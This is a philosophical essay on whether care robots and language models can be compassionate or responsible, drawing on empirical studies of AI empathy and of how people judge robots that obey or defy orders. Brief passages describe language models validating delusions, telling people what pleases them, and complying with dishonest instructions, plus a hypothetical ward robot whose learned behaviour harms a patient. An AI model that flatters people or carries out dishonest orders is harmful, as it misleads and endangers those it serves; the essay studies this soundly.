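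In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared autistic people with psychopaths to defend Kant against Hume. She argued that many autistic people are highly conscientious, although they have trouble putting themselves in someone else's place. They work out explicitly what they owe to others and take it seriously, while psychopaths don't, however well they read faces. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on being concerned to act on reasons, not on having empathy.

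Victoria McGeer and others replied that this concern itself involves feeling. If an autistic man is distressed to learn that he has hurt a friend, his conscientiousness shows at most that a person can be moral without being quick to read other people, not that anyone could be moral without emotion. Even describing autistic people as slow to read others may be unfair, because non-autistic people also misread autistic people. The sociologist Damian Milton calls this the "double empathy problem".

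The evidence on psychopathy is also mixed. In the 1990s James Blair found that psychopathic offenders were poor at distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. But offenders may call everything seriously wrong to look good. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive by telling inmates how many acts on a list were moral wrongs. Inmates' overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well they identified the moral wrongs. So psychopaths may know what is wrong and lack only the motive to avoid it.

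This gives some support to the view that caring matters more than reading people well. A robot that recognises fear but is unmoved by it resembles a psychopath in that respect. However, a psychopath also gets bored, wants money and enjoys winning, while a ward robot has no such interests to pursue at the patient's expense unless somebody gives it some.

### The medication-reminder robot

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson made the best-documented early attempt to build a caring robot on an ethical principle. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), they describe how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. Nao can walk to a patient, bring the drug, and talk to him. If the patient refuses, Nao can email an overseer, usually a doctor.

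The robot weighs three duties: making sure the patient benefits from the drug, preventing the harm that missing it might cause, and respecting his autonomy, his right to decide for himself. Nagging him or reporting him too soon would violate his autonomy. Philosophers call such duties *prima facie* because each one holds unless a stronger duty overrides it.

A list of duties needs a rule for which duty takes priority when they conflict. The Andersons did not write that rule themselves. They started from an older dilemma in medical ethics, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept his decision or try again to change his mind. They scored each option on each duty from −2 (a severe violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction). For example, if the patient is refusing a life-saving drug out of irrational fear, accepting his refusal scores badly on preventing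 harm, while trying again scores well on preventing harm and slightly badly on autonomy.

This scheme allowed 18 possible cases. The Andersons took the right answers from published discussions by medical ethicists and assumed that ethicists in general would agree. They gave a learning program four of the cases, plus the same four in reverse as examples of wrong answers. The program began with the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other. It then added conditions until its rule covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The finished rule also gave the answer that ethicists endorsed in the other 14 cases. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would even slightly violate the duty to prevent harm, or severely violate the duty to do good.

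A simplified example shows how such a rule leads the robot to contact a human. A dose is due at 10 p.m. The doctor enters that after four hours, missing it could do considerable harm (2 on the scale) and the patient would lose some benefit (1). If the levels change at a steady rate, harm grows by 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 an hour and lost benefit by 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 an hour. Suppose a level of −1 counts as a violation and −2 as a severe one. At ten the robot brings the drug, and the patient refuses it.

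| Time | Preventing harm: notify / don't | Doing good: notify / don't | Autonomy: notify / don't | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 | Accepts the refusal |
| 11 p.m. | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.25 / −0.25 | −1 / +1 | Waits |
| Midnight | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 | −1 / +1 | Emails the doctor |

At midnight, subtracting the score for staying silent from the score for notifying gives +2 for harm, +1 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. The robot checks these differences against the rule instead of adding them up. The rule ranks any violation of the duty to prevent harm above a minor intrusion on the patient's autonomy. If only the benefit had been at stake, its level would have fallen no further than −1 by two in the morning. That is not a severe violation, so the robot would have left him alone.

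The robot sends the email at midnight, but people made almost all of the moral choice beforehand. Ethicists decided which refusals a health worker should challenge. The Andersons chose the duties and the scale, and decided to trust those ethicists. The doctor supplied the figures for this drug, and if she had entered eight hours instead of four, the robot would have waited until two. The learning program contributed a rule that the Andersons believe nobody had stated before, although it was implicit in the ethicists' answers. But the program learned the rule while they were designing the software, and the robot only applies it. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, writes that the programmers of Winfield's rescue robot effectively determine what it chooses. Here, the ethicists, the Andersons and the doctor together do the same.

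Under the rule that the program learned, health workers should challenge a patient's refusal only if it is not fully autonomous. Anderson and Anderson leave this condition out when they state the principle for the robot, although they assume that the patient is a competent adult. The robot may therefore report a man who has thought carefully about a drug's side effects and would rather do without it. It has no means of raising the moral question of whether reporting him is right.

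The robot acts for the patient's good, but it doesn't notice suffering at all, which is surprising because noticing is the easiest of the four parts of compassion. It calculates from the doctor's input and the time, so its figures would be the same if the patient were weeping or asleep. The Andersons imagine a fuller version, EthEl, that would fetch a nurse for a resident in distress because ignoring her would violate the duty to prevent harm. They also think a machine could perceive people's emotions and include them in its calculations without having any itself. Such a machine would notice suffering but, by design, would not be moved by it.

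Sharkey doubts that "ethical" is the right word for these robots, because much of what they do concerns safety more than ethics. She thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence than to keep trying to give them that competence. The reminder robot is a fairly mild case, because the worst it can do to a patient who refuses is tell a doctor. The case for her view would be much stronger with a robot that had to decide whether to hold a struggling patient's arm.

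### A language model that comforts a patient

Suppose the patient, awake at three in the morning, types into his phone that he has an operation tomorrow and is afraid he won't wake up from it. A language model answers that this sounds frightening and that many people feel the same the night before surgery. It asks what worries him most and suggests telling the nurse on duty.

A language model's consoling reply can't be traced to a doctor's figures and a rule, because part of its kindness comes from other people. The psychologist Mark Thornton, whose work the Association for Psychological Science describes, argues that such replies are a synthesis of human empathy, since models learn from countless people consoling one another in writing. He compares this to Francis Galton's finding in 1906 that the average of hundreds of guesses at an animal's weight was more accurate than most of the individual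 guesses. On this account, models are good at comforting people because averaging removes each person's clumsiness.

The model's developer narrowed down what it would do with that material by deciding that it should be supportive and rewarding supportive answers during training. If the hospital provides the app, its staff may have added an instruction to be gentle with patients. These people made moral choices about frightened people in general, but none of them chose to ask this man what worried him most. The model's processing of his message determined that question, so if a language model makes any moral choices of its own, it makes them at this step.

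We can test whether it does with cases where comforting someone and helping him require different things. If the patient adds that his chest has started to hurt, the compassionate reply is to tell him to press the call button, even if this frightens him more. A model that has only learned to make people feel better might reassure him instead. Researchers have documented conversations in which AI systems validated people's delusions or encouraged harmful decisions, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The psychologist Desmond Ong warns that validating language can do serious harm in the wrong context. Someone who wants to relieve a person's suffering will sometimes have to tell him what he doesn't want to hear, so a model that never does this is probably trying to please.

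### Experiments on machine empathy

Psychologists have mostly studied how compassionate machines seem to people. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from people and from GPT-4. The human replies came from five members of the public whom the researchers had chosen as the most compassionate of ten in the first two studies, and from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line in the last two. A total of 556 participants rated the replies for compassion from 1 to 5.

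| Human writers | Did raters know who wrote what? | Raters | AI's mean | Humans' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected members of the public | No | 54 | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| Selected members of the public | Half of them did | 197 | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Half of them did | 247 | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 58 | 3.91 | 3.41 |

Raters who didn't know who had written the replies scored the AI's 0.83 points higher than the crisis-line volunteers', while raters who knew scored them 0.38 points higher. Even the raters who knew preferred the AI's reply 62 per cent of the time. The volunteers were at a disadvantage, however, because they are trained to talk to callers on the telephone and here they were writing to imaginary people who couldn't answer. The raters were also third parties rather than the people in distress.

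*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers eight studies that measured empathy. In most of them, the AI's answers scored at least as high as the doctors'. In one, clinicians judged 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. Those doctors were answering strangers on a public internet forum, so their replies are a poor guide to how they treat patients in person.

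Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. In one study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote a reply. Those who believed that a person had replied found the reply more empathic by 0.34 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a different model and 272 participants, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

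According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference when the reply mainly showed understanding, but it mattered when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. People seem willing to believe that a machine has noticed their distress, but not that it was moved by it. Given the choice, many preferred to wait for a human, and according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), some would have waited days or weeks. A few chose to wait just to have a person read what they had written, even though they would get no reply.

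Two studies from 2026 complicate this. Festor and colleagues showed 641 people relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4, labelled as human, as AI, or not at all. Readers rated the AI's advice higher for cognitive empathy (4.08 against 3.56 out of 5) and motivational empathy (4.23 against 3.92), but ratings for emotional empathy did not reliably differ. The labels had no clear effect on any of these ratings, possibly because participants were judging advice to someone else, whereas those in the study that Zhao repeated had just described their own emotional experience.

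In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them, with both sources truthfully labelled. In the first three studies, people chose a human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI. The AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. It was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote them, but only 0.18 points for empathy in the third, which used replies by crisis responders and other selected writers.

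The preference for humans makes sense if people want more from empathy than well-chosen words. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people can use human empathy to predict future support, because someone who makes an effort for them now is more likely to support them later. A reply that took no effort gives them no reason to expect this. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), Anat Perry reports experiments in which the effort that people saw in a human response strongly predicted how much empathy and trust they felt. However, Wenger and colleagues' participants thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, which is hard to reconcile with this account. They may have been judging effort by length and polish, which a language model can produce easily.

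Ratings like these show that a model can identify what someone is feeling from a written description and find words that most readers think kind, but they are poor evidence about the writer. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, the ratings differed between the two groups even though an AI wrote every reply and whatever compassion it had was the same for both. In the study by Festor and colleagues, people read advice that they knew an AI had written and rated the statement that its author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations. Their average answer was 3.23 out of 5, slightly closer to agreement than to disagreement. Few of them can have believed that GPT-4 had experienced something like a break-up, so they were presumably describing how the text sounded.

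The same caution applies to the humans. The crisis-line volunteers scored lower for compassion than a machine, but they give up their evenings to talk to strangers in despair, which is much better evidence that they want to relieve suffering than anything they could write in a paragraph. Ovsyannikova, Rubin, Wenger and their colleagues also asked their models for empathetic replies, so their studies can't show whether a model would have offered comfort without being asked.

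### Compassion as part of the job

Nurses also show compassion because somebody requires it of them. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study based mainly on flight attendants. She distinguished two kinds. In surface acting, a worker changes only her outward expression, as when a flight attendant smiles at a man she can't stand. In deep acting, she tries to change the feeling itself. She might tell herself that the man is rude because he is afraid of flying, until she begins to feel sorry for him and can smile without effort.

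Meacham and Studley, in *Care is in the Air*, cite research on nurses who control their own emotions while trying to change a patient's, for example by using a soothing voice to calm a frightened child. Over years, having to suppress their real feelings contributes to burnout.

A nurse who surface acts hides her irritation or exhaustion because she decides that the patient needs kindness more than he needs her honest mood. That decision can be compassionate even when her smile is false. The robot also produces a soothing voice without the feeling, but it isn't surface acting as the nurse is, because it has nothing to hide. Its gentle voice therefore takes no effort and is no evidence of self-control.

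Deep acting is further from anything the robot is known to do. A nurse who is annoyed with a demanding patient may stop outside his door and remind herself that he hasn't slept for three nights. She starts without one part of compassion and uses the other parts to produce it. It would be unfair to call the result fake just because her job requires it. If anything, she deserves more credit than Kant's sympathetic man, because she has had to work for the warmth that he has by temperament.

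| Carer | Notices suffering | Is moved by it | Wants to relieve it | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who is surface acting | Yes | Not at the moment | Often | Yes |
| Nurse who is deep acting | Yes | Yes, after some effort | Yes | Yes |
| Medication-reminder robot | No | No sign of it | Only in that it weighs duties to the patient | Yes |
| Language model | Yes, from what he writes | No agreed test | Disputed | Only in words |

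An employer can't fully control deep acting, because a supervisor can hear a nurse's tone of voice but can't tell whether she has talked herself into caring. A robot's makers, however, can specify all the kind behavior the hospital will see.

### Whether simulated care is deceptive

Some critics think machine compassion is worse than incomplete. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that when robots make old people happy, they usually do so because those people mistakenly believe the robots have qualities they lack. In a passage that Meacham and Studley quote, the Sparrows call these beliefs "delusions" and say that they are what make people feel loved or cared for. A person might openly insist that the robot is pleased to see her, or might respond to the robot as if it cared without ever thinking that it does.

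The sociologist Sherry Turkle makes a related complaint in *Alone Together* (2011). She describes an elderly woman, hurt because her son has broken off contact, who strokes a robotic seal called Paro and tells it that she knows it is sad too. The woman seems comforted. The scene troubles Turkle because the seal understands nothing the woman says, and because its company makes it easier for other people to stay away. Turkle's objection would stand even if the woman knew what Paro was, because she would still be alone.

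The experiments bear on the Sparrows' claim. Half the raters in two of the studies by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, and all of them in a third, knew which replies an AI had written, as did everyone in the studies by Wenger and colleagues. These participants still found the AI's replies more compassionate or more comforting than the human ones, so a machine's words can have an effect without conscious false beliefs. But part of the effect does depend on belief, since the labels in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues made a difference. The Sparrows could also say that well-informed participants were responding unconsciously as if someone cared. That is possible, but it is hard to see what experiment could show it to be false.

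Mark Coeckelbergh defends simulation in *Moral Appearances* (2010). He accepts that present-day robots lack feelings, and that one that only followed rules would be a kind of psychopath. But he thinks engineers might build robots that learn to display emotion convincingly, and that these could have a place in our moral lives. This worries him less than it worries the Sparrows because people also rely on appearances when dealing with each other. A patient, for example, can judge a nurse's feelings only from her face and voice.

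Meacham and Studley go further and argue that the robot need not deceive anyone. In their view, care consists of movements that respond to someone's vulnerability and give that person good reason to expect more such responses, so it exists between people rather than inside them. They borrow an example from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who says that a furious man's anger is in his shouting and gestures, not hidden in his mind. If care is like that, a robot that turns towards a crying patient, speaks softly and stays has helped to create real care, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

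Both replies are right that people judge care by what they can observe. But a patient who can't observe his nurse's feelings can still be wrong about them, and he may find out. If he overhears her mocking him in the corridor, he will feel that she deceived him, even though her movements at his bedside were faultless, because he took them as a sign that she cared about him. The Sparrows' point is that a robot may have no feelings for its movements to indicate.

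In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) argues that a machine could have the empathy that morality requires, and that this empathy consists in what the machine does. On her account, a moral machine must have a body or another way to affect the physical world, learn from its mistakes, show empathy in its actions, and aim at the good. Empathy requires it to recognise that others have their own thoughts and needs, and to read cues such as body language and tone of voice. It must also be able to tell whom to help, so that it rushes to a falling toddler but not to a falling magazine rack. DeBaets thinks we can set aside whether the machine is conscious, because its decisions and actions matter at least as much as what lies behind them.

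This deals well with noticing and acting but is less clear about the two parts in between. DeBaets says that emotion is necessary for machine morality and that the machine must desire to be moral, yet she describes its empathy almost entirely as sensing and responding. A critic will say that she has left out what made empathy seem important. She could answer that nobody can say what a machine that always responded well would lack. The medication-reminder robot falls short of her own standard either way, because it neither learns on the ward nor detects the patient's mood.

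Others defend simulated care on the basis of its results. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, point out that machines can express empathy without some human biases, such as feeling more for those close to us than for strangers. They admit there are serious pitfalls but think these expressions of empathy could improve people's lives. On a ward with one nurse and thirty beds, a patient without a robot may have no company.

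A hospital can get that benefit and avoid most of the deception by being careful about what the robot says. "I know how you feel" and "I've been worried about you" are probably false when a robot says them. The robot could instead say "You sound frightened, and I can stay until you fall asleep", which describes only what it can detect and do. Even with careful wording, some patients with dementia will take the robot for a person, or forget by morning what the staff told them about it, so the Sparrows' objection still applies to them.

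The political theorist Joan Tronto lists four elements of care: attentiveness, competence, responsiveness and responsibility. Meacham and Studley think a robot could show the first three, but they admit that responsibility is harder, because it seems to require that others can hold you to account and perhaps that sanctions matter to you. Their simplest solution is to drop responsibility from the list, on the grounds that a carer who behaves predictably already gives the patient what he needs. But suppose a robot has sat with a patient every night for a month and then, after a software update, doesn't come. He will be surprised, because he had good reason to expect it. If a nurse had let him down in the same way, he could also ask her why, and she would owe him an answer.

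## Who is responsible, and how people judge machines that obey

If a robot stops coming and can't answer for it, the patient will want someone else to. He could ask the nurse who relied on the robot, the hospital that bought it or the company that updated its software. Philosophers disagree about whether the robot itself can also be held responsible, and psychologists have tested how ordinary people judge robots.

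### Bryson's case for keeping responsibility with people

Bryson thinks that a society confers moral agency, so she treats a robot's responsibility as a matter for people to decide. People make robots and, over generations, moral systems, and she proposes two standards for fitting them together. A moral system should be coherent, which rules out demands that nobody can meet, and new norms should disrupt existing ones as little as possible.

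She thinks that, by those standards, responsibility should stay with a machine's owner or operator, or with its manufacturer if the machine malfunctions. Bryson (2010) had already argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that robots should have neither legal nor moral responsibility, because people own them and determine their goals.

Much of her argument concerns what could happen if robots took the blame. Citizens might blame a robot for needless deaths in a war instead of the politician who sent it. A company could blame its decision to replace staff on the machines that replaced them. It could also set up artificial legal persons with hardly any money and shift its taxes and liabilities onto them. Bankrupting one of these, or somehow jailing it, would deter nobody.

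Robots are also difficult to influence with sanctions. The threat of dismissal influences a nurse because she would mind losing her job. For a threat to work the same way on a robot, engineers would have to build one that could suffer. Bryson thinks that would be wrong when they can build useful machines that don't suffer.

Someone might object that a robot could act of its own accord, in ways its makers never intended. Bryson responds by asking whether it would be moral to build a machine that would, of its own volition, choose anything but the most moral action, which she admits is a trick question. She thinks "of its own volition" would make sense only if the makers had made the machine's workings so obscure that nobody could predict what it would do. Makers who did that deliberately would be negligent. She doesn't regard machine learning as obscure in this sense, because engineers understand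 its principles and can test how a system responds.

In *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, a post for the technology policy centre Princeton CITP, Bryson says that people have "full authorship" over robots' capacities, including their goals. This is hard to defend for language models, whose developers often find abilities they didn't plan. But her argument doesn't depend on full authorship. A dog's owner is responsible for an animal she didn't design and can't fully control, because she chose to keep it and could have put it on a lead. The makers of a ward robot have at least that much control over it.

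A stronger objection is that blame needn't move from one party to another. A court can convict both the officer who gave a criminal order and the soldier who carried it out, so a society could in principle blame the robot as well without excusing anybody. Bryson worries that people with good lawyers would prevent this. There is some evidence that machines make it easier to do wrong indirectly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues let people profit by misreporting die rolls. People asked for more cheating when they could set a machine a general goal than when they had to tell it precisely what to do. Language models were also far more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

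Bryson finds only one argument for treating machines as moral agents persuasive. An artificial intelligence might become so complex that this would be the simplest way to control it, and its benefits might outweigh the loss of some human responsibility. She replies that nobody has shown this to be necessary, and that we shouldn't give up responsibility because of a speculation. Another weakness is that praise and sanctions control only something that responds to them. Before relying on them, we would have to understand the machine's motives at least well enough to know that it would respond.

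### Gogoshin's rule-abiding robots

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, also starts from what societies do but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that responsible agents are fitting targets of reactions such as resentment and gratitude, and that these agents make up the moral community. Gogoshin then asks what people can detect and encourage through these reactions.

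Her answer is behaviour, because we can't see one another's motives, we seldom ask people why they did the right thing, and the explanations they give afterwards are unreliable. The reactions also work largely by conditioning. In her example, a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, and he may keep his next promise to avoid being resented again. But the resentment isn't the reason breaking the promise was wrong, so it needn't make him any more responsive to that reason. Gogoshin writes that in this respect "we are programming one another".

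She argues that if our practices can detect and produce only reliable behaviour, responsible agency can't require more than that. A robot that could reliably follow its society's moral norms would be responsible, and so would belong to the moral community. She leaves to others the question of whether engineers can build one. She denies that such a robot would have moral autonomy, which requires acting directly on moral reasons. But she warns that a stricter test of responsibility would probably exclude many people who now belong to the moral community.

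Gogoshin's argument is weak where it moves from what we can observe to what we are judging. A doctor who can examine only symptoms is still trying to identify the disease. Relatives who resent a nurse for not coming usually stop when they learn that she was resuscitating someone else. They were right about what she did and have changed their minds only about her reasons. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible, which has the odd consequence that the most persistent wrongdoers would be among the least responsible.

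She concedes that blaming a robot would be unsatisfying. It can't feel guilty or accept forgiveness, which leaves what she calls a "blame vacuum", and people might use it as a scapegoat. But she argues that an agent can be responsible even if actively blaming it is never appropriate. She notes that some human wrongdoers can't make amends, for example because of addiction or mental disorder. She recommends "alternative accountability structures" for them, institutions that take responsibility on a wrongdoer's behalf and look after the victim, and suggests extending these to robots.

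On the ward, such an arrangement might mean that a staff member explains to the patient why the robot didn't come, and that the hospital pays for any harm. Bryson could accept that. In practice, the two disagree mainly about whether to call the robot responsible as well. Bryson objects that somebody would exploit the label.

### When nobody is fairly to blame

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a learning machine does harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued from a similar idea in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and it has since learned things they didn't put in. The officer who sent it didn't choose these targets. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer.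 Sparrow believes a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes armies shouldn't use such weapons.

A ward robot could create the same responsibility gap. Suppose it passes every reasonable test and then learns, over months of night shifts, that some patients settle faster when it leaves. One night it leaves a woman, and she falls while trying to follow it. The manufacturer tested the robot, the hospital followed the manual, and the nurse had no reason to suspect anything.

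Bryson would ask whether anyone should have let the robot keep learning among patients. She holds that designers have a duty to watch and account for even surprising effects, just as a driver who kills someone by accident may still be guilty of manslaughter. On this view, there is no responsibility gap when somebody was careless. If everybody took proper care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a well-tested drug causes a reaction that no trial could have revealed. The hospital can still owe the woman an explanation and compensation.

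Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for what a military robot does. A hospital could appoint someone in the same way. That person could explain, apologise and resign if the robot caused harm, and would have a strong motive to check it before it started work. But agreeing to answer for a machine doesn't make someone guilty of what it does, just as guaranteeing a friend's loan doesn't put someone at fault if the friend defaults.

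Naming the robot as the responsible party in the incident report would fill the gap only formally, because the woman would be no closer to a meaningful apology. John Danaher adds that people often want to see a wrongdoer suffer, and calls the lack of a suitable target a "retribution gap". Gogoshin sets this aside because she thinks the desire for retribution is morally suspect. She may be right, but people who have that desire could still direct it at a nurse who happened to be nearby.

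### A nurse with orders to use force

Obeying a kind order reveals little about a nurse, so it is more useful to know how people judge a human or robot nurse who is given a doubtful one. To test this, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) wrote a story for *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, set in 2035. A patient in compulsory treatment at a Finnish hospital refuses his medicine, and the chief physician tells the nurse that the patient must take it. The nurse is either Lena, who knows from experience that the medicine isn't indispensable, or a robot with the same information in its database. The nurse then either forces the patient to take the medicine or defies the doctor and respects the patient's wishes.

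The researchers first discussed the story with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, who heard only the version in which a robot uses force. Most reacted with fear or aversion, mainly because the patient no longer had a say. Some were so focused on this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Two thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, about half held her responsible, though they still thought the doctor highly responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible, but they were adamant that it wasn't the robot.

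They disagreed about whether it would be worse for a human to use force. Some thought it would, because a human would know what she was doing. Others said she could at least explain herself, or go back and ask the doctor what the order meant.

In the four main experiments, each participant read one version of the story and rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten statements, for example that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. The paper gives a total of 2,150 participants, but the samples it describes add up to 2,103 before exclusions.

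| Participants | What else varied | How far the robot scored below the human for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online, after exclusions | Nurse competent or incompetent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| 268 visitors to a library in Helsinki | Patient alive or dead the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | Supervising doctor human or AI | 1.44 |

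The last figure looks too large. The test statistic beside it suggests an average gap of about 0.7, so 1.44 is probably the sum of the gaps under the two kinds of doctor. Either way, people consistently judged a robot that used force more harshly than a nurse who did the same, but they judged a robot that refused about as favourably as a human who refused, or more so. The effect was modest. The combination of who acted and what they did accounted for 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

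On average, people preferred nurses who refused, but this preference was consistent only for robots. Participants rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for obeying than for refusing, presumably because they trusted the doctor's judgement more than hers. Another experiment, with 403 people recruited mainly through student unions, found the same reversal for a human nurse whom her colleagues disliked. Neither reversal occurred for robots. If the patient died, participants rated the human nurse about the same whether she had obeyed or refused. The death lowered ratings overall, although participants weren't told that the nurse's actions had caused it.

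Participants approved of refusal most when a robot defied an AI doctor. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people want robots that can disregard orders in favour of moral principles, but acknowledge that people may simply want robots to respect patients. The experiments can't separate these explanations because disobeying the doctor and respecting the patient were the same act in every version. It would help to test a story in which the doctor forbids force and the robot uses it anyway, which few participants would be likely to approve of.

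### Defying a military order

The results differ in a case involving military orders. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to launch the missile, which would endanger a child, or cancel the strike, which would risk a terrorist attack. Some 72 per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51 per cent about the drone. More than 80 per cent of those who were comfortable said that the agent should launch, whichever agent it was.

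People blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and they found it more acceptable for an AI than for a human to defy the order. This difference shrank when the story freed both from their superiors' orders. Malle and colleagues think people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which justifies his obedience and makes cancelling a breach of duty. People don't see an AI as belonging to the chain in the same way, so the chain of command does less to justify the AI's actions.

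The same idea could explain the harsher view of the robot nurse. If an order protects a human subordinate from blame better than it protects a machine, people will forgive Lena for obeying the chief physician more readily than they forgive the robot. Neither group of researchers tested this directly. People blamed the human pilot for refusing, however, but approved when the competent human nurse refused, probably because most of them thought launching was right and forcing an inessential medicine on a patient was wrong.

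Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, conclude from research of this kind that many people are inclined to judge machines' life-and-death decisions and apply the same norms to them as to humans. But in a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues, people more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

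### Whether machines should decide at all

Laakasuo and colleagues asked how well the robot had acted. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked whether a machine should make such decisions at all. Participants rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The last column shows the gap in standard deviations, and a gap above about 0.8 usually counts as large.

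| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

The aversion remained in later experiments where the decision turned out well. It was weaker when the machine only gave advice, or when the story made the machine's superior expertise very obvious.

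Bigman and Gray trace the aversion partly to a belief that machines lack minds. Participants rated the parole computer's ability to reason at 2.73 out of 5 and its capacity to feel at 1.20. Both ratings helped account statistically for how unacceptable they found its decisions. The evidence that feeling matters is mixed, however, because an experiment designed to make a machine seem more able to feel didn't reduce the aversion.

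These results don't have to conflict with the approval that robot nurses earned by refusing, because someone can think that an agent shouldn't be making a decision and still think that it decided well. If a ten-year-old had to choose whether to call an ambulance for her grandfather, we could regret that the choice fell to her and still praise her for getting it right. Experiments on end-of-life care also suggest that people's judgments depend on what the machine does. People approved less of an AI doctor than of a human one for withdrawing life support, but not for keeping a patient on it.

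A third question is what the act reveals about the character of whoever performed it. In *Artificial virtue*, Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of humans and AIs behaving virtuously or viciously in matters of truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. People attributed virtue and vice less strongly to the AIs than to the humans, and gave more varied and complicated reasons for their answers about the AIs. Shank, North and colleagues (2021) found the same difference in *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* Beliefs about whether the agent could think and feel helped to explain the difference, and beliefs about feeling explained more of it than beliefs about thinking.

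| Study | What people judged | Machines compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray | Whether the agent should decide | Less acceptable, even with a good outcome |
| Laakasuo and colleagues | How good the act was | Worse for using force, much the same or better for refusing |
| Malle and colleagues | How much blame the agent deserved | Less blame for defying the order |
| Gamez and colleagues | How virtuous or vicious the agent was | Weaker in both directions |

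Together, the studies suggest that most people think it is worse for a robot nurse to force medicine on a patient than for a human nurse to do so, but consider the robot less wicked for doing it. These judgments make sense together if people separate, as Arpaly does, whether an act is right from the credit or discredit due to whoever performs it. They also suggest that a robot that stayed with a frightened patient would get less credit for kindness than a human nurse who did the same.

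Nearly all of these machines exist only in stories a few paragraphs long. With language models, researchers can ask people to judge real output. When Aharoni and colleagues hid the source, people rated GPT-4 as more virtuous than human writers. Participants in the study by Gamez and colleagues knew which agents were AIs and rated them as less virtuous than humans. Labelling an agent as an AI may be enough to reduce the credit people give it, though the two tasks also differed in many other ways. Neither result shows whom people would blame if a language model carried out a harmful order.

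### From judging a machine to recognising a moral agent

People can judge what a machine did without thinking it is a moral agent. The care home residents thought the robot had done something frightening, but most blamed a doctor or a programmer. A participant who agrees that a robot's action was "inhumane" may be describing what happened to the patient. People also tend to answer whatever a survey asks, and almost half of the respondents in the missile study weren't comfortable judging the drone.

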